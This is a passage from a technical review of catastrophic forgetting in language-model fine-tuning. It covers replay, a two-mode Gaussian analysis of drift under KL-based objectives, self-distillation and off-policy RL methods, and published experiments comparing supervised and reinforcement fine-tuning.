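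Task accuracy measures forgetting more directly than pretraining loss does. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a series of tasks. Before each new task, the latest version of the model answered a small sample of earlier prompts, and the answers that scored well were added to the training data. In the hardest case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, backward transfer was −13.93 with no replay, −2.29 when the sample was 1% of the earlier prompts and −0.65 at 10%. The result at 1% was 46% closer to zero than the result from a tuned version of ordinary replay. Here too, the model can identify the task from the prompt, so a small share of old examples can prevent much of the forgetting.

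Replay can even improve performance on the new task. The two-mode model rules this out, because in it any old data move the optimum away from the new distribution. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, gave 150-million-parameter models only 4 million tokens of new data. With the right amount of generic web text mixed in, the models reached a loss that would otherwise have required up to 1.87 times as much new data. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at web navigation by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The two-mode model assumes unlimited new data, so it leaves out the overfitting that a small fine-tuning set can cause.

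The two-mode model also assumes that the network has room for both behaviours. Marek and colleagues tested this by pretraining 6-million-parameter models mostly on English and then fine-tuning them on Spanish with the KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little capacity left, and its English got worse whenever its Spanish improved. A stronger penalty preserved more English but left the model worse at Spanish.

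## How an old mode shifts, and what nearly on-policy training does to it

A behaviour can keep its share of a model's responses and still get worse. After fine-tuning, a model might refuse harmful requests as often as before but start including some of the harmful detail in its refusals. In the two-mode model, this is old-component drift. The old component keeps its weight, unlike in mass forgetting, but its parameters move away from the correct ones.

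To study drift, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan let training change the components' means as well as their weights. They place the old component at its correct position and calculate the gradient with respect to its mean. An objective has bounded drift if this gradient shrinks towards zero in the case of interest, here when the modes are far apart. The definition limits how fast the old component starts to move, but not how far it might eventually move.

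### Two opposing pushes on the old mean

The old mode is at 0 on a line, the target's new mode is at $\delta$, and every component has a standard deviation of 1. The model's new component is at $d$, which equals $\delta$ only once the model has learned the new behaviour. Training minimises reverse KL to the target, which is a mixture of the old and new modes.

The gradient on the old mean is $\beta$ times the average slope of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi^*(y))$ over responses from the old component. For a mixture of equally wide bell curves, the slope of the log density at $y$ is a weighted average of the two means, minus $y$, with the responsibilities as weights. When the target's slope is subtracted from the model's, $y$ cancels and leaves

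$$\big(1-r_{\text{old}}(y)\big)\,d \;-\; \big(1-s_{\text{old}}(y)\big)\,\delta.$$

Here $r_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the old component's responsibility under the model, and $s_{\text{old}}(y)$ is its responsibility under the target. Averaging over old responses gives Theorem 2.3 of the paper:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m_{\text{old}}}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = \beta\,\big(\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\,d - \varepsilon_{\text{target}}\,\delta\big).$$

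The two $\varepsilon$ terms are misassignment probabilities, the average chance of attributing an old response to the new component. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first term pushes the old component away from the model's new component, and the second pulls it towards the target's new mode.

If the model has reached the target, then $d = \delta$ and $\beta = \alpha$, the misassignment probabilities are equal, and the two terms cancel exactly. By Theorem 2.2, this point is a global minimum with a divergence of zero, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will reach it.

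### How overlap limits the drift

The Bhattacharyya coefficient limits the misassignment probabilities, just as it limits the leakage in mass forgetting. For two densities $f$ and $g$ it is $\int\sqrt{f(y)\,g(y)}\,dy$, which for these bell curves equals $e^{-\delta^2/8}$. Since $a+b$ is never less than $2\sqrt{ab}$, the chance of attributing an old response to the new component is at most

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}\;e^{-d^2/8}$$

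for the model, and the target's bound has $\alpha$ and $\delta$ in place of $\beta$ and $d$. With equal weights the square root is 1. Numerical integration gives the exact probabilities for comparison:

| Separation | Bound on misassignment | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.0056 | 0.0021 |

Tripling the separation from 2 to 6 makes misassignment about a hundred times rarer, so the old behaviours most exposed to drift are those that resemble the new one. If a developer teaches a model a new layout for mathematical proofs, this account predicts more damage to its old proofs than to its poetry.

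However, the distance that matters early in training is $d$, not $\delta$. With equal weights in both model and target, the gradient on a correct old mean is:

| Target's new mode | Model's new component | Gradient on old mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.22 |

While the model's new component is still close to the old one, training can shift the old one even if the target's new mode is far away. The paper's claim that drift decays exponentially with the separation of the modes therefore holds only once the new component has moved away. A new behaviour that begins as a small variation on an old one would not meet this condition. The disturbance can be temporary, because the target includes the old mode and training pulls the old component back towards it.

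### Drift under other objectives

Training with forward KL on new data alone also causes little drift in this model. A new response moves the old mean only in proportion to the old component's responsibility for that response, which is tiny when the modes are far apart. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan credit forward KL with controlling drift but call this unimportant because the old component loses all its weight.

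Reverse KL loses its protection if the target leaves out the old mode. Setting $\alpha = 0$ makes $\varepsilon_{\text{target}}$ equal to 1, so nothing offsets the pull of the new mode. The table below compares the pull on a correct old mean towards the new mode when the new component is also correct and the model's weights are equal:

| Separation | Reverse KL to an equal mixture | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, new mode only |
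|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.069 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.0062 | 3.0 |

With the same new-only target, reverse KL moves the old component much harder than forward KL does, and the gap widens with separation.

### Convergence close to the solution

Theorem 2.4 shows that reverse KL to the mixture falls exponentially near the solution when the old mean is fixed and the weight and new mean are trained in infinitely small steps. The guaranteed rate is the smallest curvature of the loss at the solution. For widely separated modes and $\alpha = 0.75$, this rate is about 0.19, so the loss at least halves every 3.7 units of time, or 370 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

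The theorem applies only to starting points very near the solution. In the same example, its conditions require the new component to start within about 0.2 standard deviations of its target, even if the weight is already correct. In Chen and colleagues' main simulation, the new component started more than four standard deviations away. The theorem therefore describes the end of training and can't show that reverse KL would find a new mode that the model rarely samples.

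### More modes, other shapes and other divergences

The appendices extend these results beyond two bell curves. With any finite number of components, each of the others adds a term to the gradient on a correct component, and the overlap between the two limits the size of that term. A behaviour with many close neighbours can therefore shift more than the two-mode formula suggests. Mass forgetting also still occurs, as forward KL on data from only some of the modes gives every other mode a weight of zero.

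The argument also works for log-concave densities, a family of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve, provided the slope of the log density changes smoothly. For these densities, the exact formula for drift becomes an upper bound. Proving that the bound shrinks exponentially with separation requires the stronger assumption that the tails fall at least as fast as those of some bell curve.

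For other divergences, the formula has an extra factor that depends on the ratio of the model's probability to the target's. This factor is always 1 for reverse KL and at most 1 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL. For the chi-squared divergence it has no upper limit, so a small overlap no longer guarantees a small gradient.

### Batches with no old examples

All these results use exact averages, but real training estimates the gradient from a batch. If the old weight has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 responses contains no old ones with probability $0.99^{64}$, or 53%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan call this old-mode starvation and warn that training on such a batch can act like training on new data alone.

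They prove how often starvation happens, but not how much forgetting it causes. Suppose the modes don't overlap, the new component is correct, and the old mode produces 1% of responses but has a target weight of 0.75. In the standard gradient estimate, one old response then raises the logit of the old weight about 300 times as much as one new response, so three quarters of the recovery comes from the old responses. A starved batch still raises the old weight slightly, or leaves it unchanged if the trainer subtracts the batch average, as GRPO does. So in this model starvation makes recovery slow and erratic but doesn't reverse it. In a network where both behaviours share weights, a starved batch could do more harm, because nothing in the batch would counteract a change to the old behaviour.

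Replay makes it rare for a batch to contain no old examples. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each batch is genuine old examples, the chance of this becomes $\big((1-\lambda)(1-\beta)\big)^{64}$. With 5% replay, the chance is 2%, and the average batch contains 3.8 old examples instead of 0.64.

The extra examples would change the objective if they counted fully, so the trainer multiplies each example's contribution by an importance weight,

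$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{(1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(y) + \lambda\,p_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

In this example, old responses appear about six times as often as the model would write them, but each counts about a sixth as much, so the average gradient is exactly the same as without replay.

Importance weights often cause trouble because they can be very large for responses that are rare in the data but common under the model. Here no weight can exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$, because the mix gives every response at least $1-\lambda$ times its probability under the model. With 5% replay, the limit is about 1.05.

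The trainer needs the probability of each response under $p_{\text{old}}$ to compute the weight. That probability is available if the starting model generated the old examples, but not if people wrote them. Because of the correction, replay also makes recovery steadier but, on average, no faster.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Nearly on-policy methods build their training target from the model's own distribution but may use a changed prompt, reweighted samples or an older copy of the model. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan apply the two-mode analysis to three such methods.

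Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for developers who have example responses but no reward function. One network plays two parts. As the student, it sees only the prompt $x$ and writes a response. As the teacher, it also sees an example response $c$ in its prompt, and it assigns a probability to every possible token at each point in the student's text. Training then reduces

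$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, c)\big).$$

The method needs a teacher that is better than the student but not very different from it. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the example in its prompt. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave stable but worse results, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

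In the two-mode version, the teacher and the student each have an old weight and a new mean. The student takes a step to reduce its reverse KL to the teacher, and then the teacher moves partly towards the student and partly towards a fixed anchor that represents the demonstration. Theorem 3.1 shows that if the anchor has any pull, and the student, teacher and anchor start close together, the student and teacher both end up at the anchor. The total push on a correct old mean along the way is finite.

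The model therefore keeps exactly as much old behaviour as the anchor contains. The theorem assumes that the anchor contains some, but a demonstration may not leave much. In the tool-use test, the original model failed on 58% of the prompts and the teacher failed on none, so for that 58% the old way of answering had disappeared from the target. Losing wrong answers is desirable, but a demonstration could remove a useful old style in the same way.

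The fixed anchor is also a simplification, because in SDFT the teacher's response to a demonstration changes as its weights change. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) uses a frozen teacher in its version of the loss, and this is closer to the theorem. The published objective is reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report that forward KL worked best in practice.

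SDFT has practical limits too. It needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt, and on science questions the 3-billion-parameter version did worse than SFT. It also struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, which fits the theorem's requirement that the anchor be nearby. Some forgetting remained. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) identifies a further cost in a theoretical model of reasoning: self-distillation carries over some of the original model's errors, whereas SFT can learn the correct path with probability approaching one. (Whether SDFT still forgets less than SFT with a well-chosen learning rate is a separate question.)

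### TTT-Discover

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on a single hard problem to find one excellent solution. The method ran for 50 steps of 512 attempts each on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It found GPU programs up to twice as fast as earlier ones and improved a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

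Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{\omega r(y)}\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where a larger $\omega$ favours the best attempts more strongly. At $\omega = 5$, an attempt with a reward of 1 gets 12 times the weight of one with a reward of 0.5. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes how the method sets $\omega$ separately for each group of attempts. It chooses the value at which the weights are as uneven as if half the group shared all the weight equally.

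The two-mode analysis holds $\omega$ fixed and gives the new mode a higher reward than the old one. Without the KL penalty, the best old weight is zero. If the modes don't overlap, any penalty keeps the old weight above zero, because the penalty's slope grows without limit as that weight approaches zero. If the modes overlap, the slope is finite, and the old weight still falls to zero unless $\tau$ exceeds a threshold. With a separation of 4, a starting old weight of 0.75, $\omega = 1$ and a reward gap of 1, the threshold is about 0.07.

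With the same rewards and no overlap, the best weight on the old mode is 0.37 at $\tau = 0.5$, but only one in 100,000 at $\tau = 0.05$.

The analysis is more favourable on drift, where the gradient on a correct old mean again shrinks exponentially as the modes get further apart. But this assumes that every response on the old side of a dividing line earns the same reward. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose problems with continuous rewards, such as the speed of a program. If faster programs also earn more within the old mode, the reward pulls the old mean towards them however far away the new mode is. This may not matter to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who want the solution rather than the trained model, but it would matter to a developer who kept the model for other work.

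### OAPL

Large RL systems often use separate copies of a model for writing responses and for training. The writing copy can lag behind, which makes the data off-policy. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, designed a method called OAPL that accepts this lag. It treats the lagged copy $\pi_{\text{lag}}$ as the reference in KL-penalised RL, so the tilted target satisfies

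$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{lag}}(y)} = r(y) - V, \qquad V = \tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{lag}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\tau}\big].$$

OAPL estimates $V$ from a group of responses and trains the model to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The target makes this difference zero for every response, so the target minimises the loss whichever model wrote the data. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) introduced this kind of loss for on-policy training with a fixed reference. In coding experiments, Ritter and colleagues let the copy that writes the responses fall about 400 training steps behind the copy being trained. Their model matched or beat an openly available coding model trained with GRPO, and its training used about a third as many generated responses.

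Because the target only reweights what the lagged copy already does, it can't restore a mode that the copy has lost. If the modes don't overlap, the target multiplies the copy's odds of old behaviour by $e^{-g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the new mode, so some old behaviour survives whenever the copy still has any. But the reference stays frozen only for one phase of training. OAPL then copies the current model into the reference and starts again, with no penalty for distance from the original model. If each phase reaches its target, the odds of old behaviour shrink by the same factor every time. With $\tau = 1$ and a reward gap of 1 in favour of the new mode:

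| Completed phases | Old weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

Ten phases at $\tau = 1$ have the same target as one phase at $\tau = 0.1$. We can therefore infer little about a long run from the theorem's guarantee for a single phase, unless old and new behaviours earn similar rewards.

The paper's summary table also lists exponentially small drift of the old component for OAPL, but the theorem it cites keeps that component fixed and bounds the effect of old responses on the new mean. Applying the same method to the old mean does give an exponentially small gradient at the start of a phase, but again only if the reward is constant on each side of the dividing line.

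OAPL's implementation also differs from the theory. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) points out that it uses a larger $\tau$ to compute $V$ than to penalise distance from the reference. This lowers $V$, so no probability distribution can make the squared difference zero for every response. The factor $e^{-g/\tau}$ therefore only approximates what the implemented loss favours.

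## Experiments comparing supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In 2025, three research groups independently compared SFT and RL on models with billions of parameters, and each found that RL did much less damage to old behaviour. They disagreed about why: Chen et al. and Shenfeld et al. attributed this to on-policy data, while the third group attributed it to how RL sets the size of its updates.

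### One new task at a time

Chen and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks. IFEval tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in Countdown the model must write an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target. Each training set had 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, and most runs went through it twice.

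Ordinary SFT used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct responses, up to five per prompt. GRPO sampled five new responses per prompt from the current model and gave each a reward of 1 or 0. For the two larger models, the gain on the new task and the average drop on five other tasks were, in percentage points:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
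|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The most striking result is for Llama on MMLU, where SFT learned less than GRPO and lost 38.5 points elsewhere, while GRPO lost nothing. The IFEval rows are harder to interpret because SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO on both models, so some of its extra forgetting could result from learning more.

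Another problem with the two Countdown rows is that they partly compare training with and without written reasoning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) note in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that the published SFT examples for Countdown contain only answers. GRPO left the model free to reason before answering. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 8B's win rate on the open-ended chat test AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, and Qwen 7B's fell from 36.5% to 0.4%. A model that loses every comparison has probably stopped writing normal replies. After GRPO, the win rates were 42.0% for Llama and 34.6% for Qwen.

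### Comparing the best trade-offs

Shenfeld and colleagues accounted for unequal gains by training many models with each method. In three experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. In a fourth, they trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator, and measured forgetting by its success at opening and closing drawers.

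The SFT examples again came from other models. DeepSeek-R1 attempted each mathematics problem up to 16 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers, and an older robot model supplied ten successful demonstrations for each of 100 can positions. RL used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

For the language tasks, the settings the researchers list allow 80 combinations for SFT (five learning rates, four batch sizes, two schedules, and one or two passes through the data) but only ten for RL. They plotted each trained model's accuracy on the new task against its average score on the old ones. They then found each method's Pareto frontier, the models for which no other model trained with that method scored higher on one measure without scoring lower on the other. They fitted a curve to the models within two accuracy points of the frontier.

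On the language tasks, RL models that learned more of the new task had lost almost nothing on the old ones, while SFT models lost more old-task performance as they improved on the new task. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some old performance at moderate new-task accuracy, then lost it rapidly as it approached its best scores.

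The curves are better evidence than one run per method because they compare models with the same accuracy on the new task. The larger number of settings also gave SFT more chances to find a good trade-off. But the frontier is limited by the range of settings tried, and no language-model run used a learning rate below $10^{-5}$.

The researchers repeated the chemistry experiment with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better scores and faced the same trade-off. The researchers only tested SFT at these sizes, so the results don't show whether the gap between SFT and RL persists in larger models.

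### Removing one difference at a time

GRPO differs from SFT in where its training responses come from, how it weights them, and often in having a KL penalty. Both groups removed these differences one at a time to find which one protected old behaviour.

The KL penalty seems to matter least. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, RL caused little forgetting even without it. Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs had similar trade-offs with and without it, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

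To test the weighting, Chen and colleagues replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of the advantage. When rewards are 1 or 0, REINFORCE raises the probability of correct responses and does not update on wrong ones.

| Model and new task | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 7.5 | −0.8 |
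| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 11.9 | −0.1 |

They conclude that REINFORCE can resist forgetting as well as GRPO does, and the MMLU results support this. The Countdown results are weaker evidence because the models learned much less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, so they had less opportunity to forget. On IFEval, however, GRPO's use of an advantage does seem to reduce forgetting. Llama gained about as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO but lost more than twice as much on other tasks. With REINFORCE, Qwen lost 2.9 points and gained 5.7, a worse ratio than with SFT, where it lost 5.6 and gained 24.2.

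Shenfeld and colleagues used the same algorithm, which they call 1–0 Reinforce, to ask whether RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers. On the chemistry task they compared four methods:

| Who writes the responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a preference-training method. For each prompt it takes a correct response $y_w$ and a wrong one $y_l$, and minimises

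$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - 1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the correct response becomes more likely relative to the wrong one. The correct responses came from the SFT data and the wrong ones from another model.

1–0 Reinforce had about the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO about the same as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the responses rather than on whether training included incorrect ones.

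The comparison between 1–0 Reinforce and SFT is the cleanest, because both simply raise the probability of correct responses. SimPO is a less exact counterpart to GRPO because it has a different loss and lowers the probability of wrong answers that the model might rarely have written itself. The squeezing effect is worst for such answers. SimPO's poor result shows that wrong answers from another model don't prevent forgetting, but wrong answers from the current model might still help a little, as the IFEval results suggest.

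### Seven tasks in a row

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, studied a harder case, in which one model learns many tasks in turn. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, on seven sets of questions about images, without replaying earlier data. At the end of the sequence, its scores in per cent were:

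| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all seven tasks | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| Average change from each task's best score | −10.4 | −2.3 |
| First task (ScienceQA) | 76.1 | 93.0 |
| Sixth task (PathVQA) | 62.2 | 41.3 |
| Seventh task (Super-CLEVR) | 58.2 | 54.2 |

SFT on all seven tasks at once averaged 62.9%, so GRPO came close to matching joint training. GRPO also preserved general abilities better than SFT did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the starting model scored 47.5% when it reasoned before answering. GRPO raised this to 48.3% and SFT lowered it to 30.6%. Joint SFT lowered it almost as much, to 33.2%, so learning the tasks one after another wasn't the main cause of the loss.

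GRPO forgot less than SFT but also learned some tasks less well. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, it scored 21 points lower than SFT. Its learning rate was a tenth of the SFT rate, and each result comes from a single run. RL did not always prevent forgetting, since one of the three RL algorithms tested lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

The KL penalty mattered more here than in the single-task experiments. Without it, average accuracy on the seven trained tasks was nearly the same, at 59.5%, but training became unstable in the later tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The resulting model also more often reported objects that weren't in the image. On POPE, which tests for this error and wasn't one of the trained tasks, it scored 12.4 points below the starting model when it reasoned before answering. With the penalty, GRPO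 scored 1.9 points above the starting model.

### The dispute over how RL sizes its updates

An earlier version of the paper explained the results by the size of RL's updates. If the reward for a response is $r$ and the average reward for that prompt is $\bar r$, the update is $(r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update $g$ as $g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the old tasks are to each direction in weight space. Under some simplifying assumptions, the expected risk is

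$$\text{risk of RL} \approx \mathrm{Var}(r)\times\text{risk of SFT}.$$

When rewards are 1 or 0 and the success rate is $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. An RL update would therefore carry at most about a quarter of the risk of an SFT update.

This argument doesn't fit GRPO, the method that performed best in the paper's experiments. GRPO divides $r - \bar r$ by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance in the formula, so the average squared advantage is 1 whenever the rewards differ. The only part of the argument that still applies is that a prompt causes no update if every response to it gets the same reward.

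The June 2026 version attributes RL's low forgetting to selective updates. RL updates the model mainly on questions it can sometimes answer and hardly at all on questions beyond its ability, whereas SFT updates the weights on every example, however hard. Lai and colleagues say that a rigorous theory of this effect is still missing.

The other two groups had responded to different readings of the original explanation. Chen and colleagues took it to be about a particular way of estimating the advantage, and cited their REINFORCE results against it. Shenfeld and colleagues took it to be about learning from wrong answers, and cited 1–0 Reinforce and SimPO against it. Neither set of results rules out selective updates, because under REINFORCE, too, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong.

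Self-SFT is a better test because it drops every prompt for which the starting model produced no correct response, and so never trains on the hardest questions. It still caused severe forgetting on some tasks, so skipping hard questions can't be the whole explanation.

Before each round of RL, Lai and colleagues also tried removing the questions that the model never answered correctly. This roughly halved the training data and cut the total time from 154 hours to 87. But forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5, and average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 57.5%. One likely reason is that the model would have learned to answer some of the removed questions later in training. These results provide no evidence that hard questions were causing forgetting in RL.

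### How fresh the responses need to be

Generating new responses at every step is expensive, so it would help to know how on-policy the data must be. Self-SFT is the cheapest option, since the starting model writes all the responses before training begins. For the two smaller models, Chen and colleagues report these average drops on other tasks:

| Model and new task | SFT | Self-SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
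| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

On IFEval, the model's own responses caused much less forgetting than another model's. On MMLU they caused slightly more.

Chen and colleagues then tested Iterative-SFT, in which the current model writes new responses at the start of each pass through the prompts and is trained on the correct ones with the ordinary SFT loss. They ran this on both Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU as new tasks, until accuracy on the new task matched SFT's. Accuracy on other tasks fell little or not at all compared with GRPO.

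The Iterative-SFT result is the strongest evidence in the paper for on-policy data, because the method uses no KL penalty, advantage or wrong answers and differs from Self-SFT mainly in replacing old responses with new ones. It is essentially 1–0 Reinforce with less frequent sampling.

In the first pass, Iterative-SFT and Self-SFT train on the same kind of data, because the current model is still the starting model. If all other settings were equal, the whole difference between their results would have to arise after that pass. The paper doesn't give a separate learning-rate schedule for Iterative-SFT, so a difference in settings could also have contributed.

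In another experiment, Chen and colleagues saved the responses produced during a GRPO run and used them for SFT on a fresh copy of the starting model, which hadn't written any of them. The copy improved slightly less than the GRPO-trained model and forgot only slightly more. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a small image classifier with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained classifier gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL itself.

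Sampling from the current model is therefore not strictly necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends mainly on how far training moves the model's responses from where they started, and such sampling usually keeps that distance small.

The source of the training data does not easily explain the forgetting seen with Self-SFT on MMLU. The starting model is trained on its own correct answers, which gives no obvious reason for a 34.6-point drop on other tasks. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Self-SFT but also somewhat reduced accuracy on the new task, so the size of the steps must be at least part of the cause.

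### Newer and larger experiments

Joshi and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' comparison on the two Llama models, with three random seeds for each setting. For Llama 8B on MMLU, SFT gained 9.3 points and lost 33.0 elsewhere, while GRPO gained 12.0 and lost 1.2. This replicates the original result under similar settings, but other SFT settings almost eliminated the drop on this model.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions. SFT learned the task faster than RL but forgot more.

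On larger models, RL's results are less consistent. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, then tested them on coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. RL used 48,000 problems, and SFT used 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. RL improved mathematics in both models, but on many of the other tests, the same RL data raised one model's score and lowered the other's. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's RL data improved its coding but not all of its other abilities.

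SFT still did more damage overall. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse on many tests, but it improved on some knowledge and planning tests and beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen suffered less because the solutions came from a larger model in its own family. If so, the harm from SFT on another model's data depends mainly on how closely the data resembles what the trained model would have written. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because the learning rate was fifty times higher for SFT than for RL.

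Cheng and colleagues also found that RL often made the models more accurate on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This loss is hard to detect from single-attempt accuracy. A model that solves a hard problem in 0.3% of attempts, for example, has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. If training reduces the success rate to 0.03%, that chance falls to 26%, but single-attempt accuracy on the problem falls by only 0.27 percentage points.

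RL doesn't always cause this loss. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the starting Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. But the mathematics results show that RL can suppress rare correct solutions even on the task it is improving, and this suppression wouldn't show up in the drop that Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues measured.

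## Whether distance from the starting model predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues claim that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They call this an empirical forgetting law. On this account, RL causes less forgetting because it reaches the same accuracy with a smaller KL.

The claim is surprising because prompts from the new task don't involve the old behaviour. Earlier researchers had linked forgetting to changes in a model's outputs on old tasks. If the law holds, a developer could watch for forgetting during training without old data.

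### A task with several right answers

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test called ParityMNIST. It uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but the network only has to answer with a digit of the same parity as the one shown. For an image of a 4, any even digit is correct. Language tasks can also have many correct responses.

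They pretrained a small network on 500 of these images and 500 from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with an extra input indicating which set each image came from. For each digit, they drew the pretraining label at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it got at classifying clothing.

They compared GRPO, GRPO with a KL penalty, and SFT on three sets of labels. The first set used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third was an "oracle" set, described below. They trained each method with 15 learning rates from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, which produced about 500 networks per method, including checkpoints saved midway.

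A network that had learned the pretraining labels perfectly would give each of the five correct labels a probability of 0.2. SFT on the label 0 takes probability away from the other four, although the task doesn't require it. RL gives all five labels the same reward.

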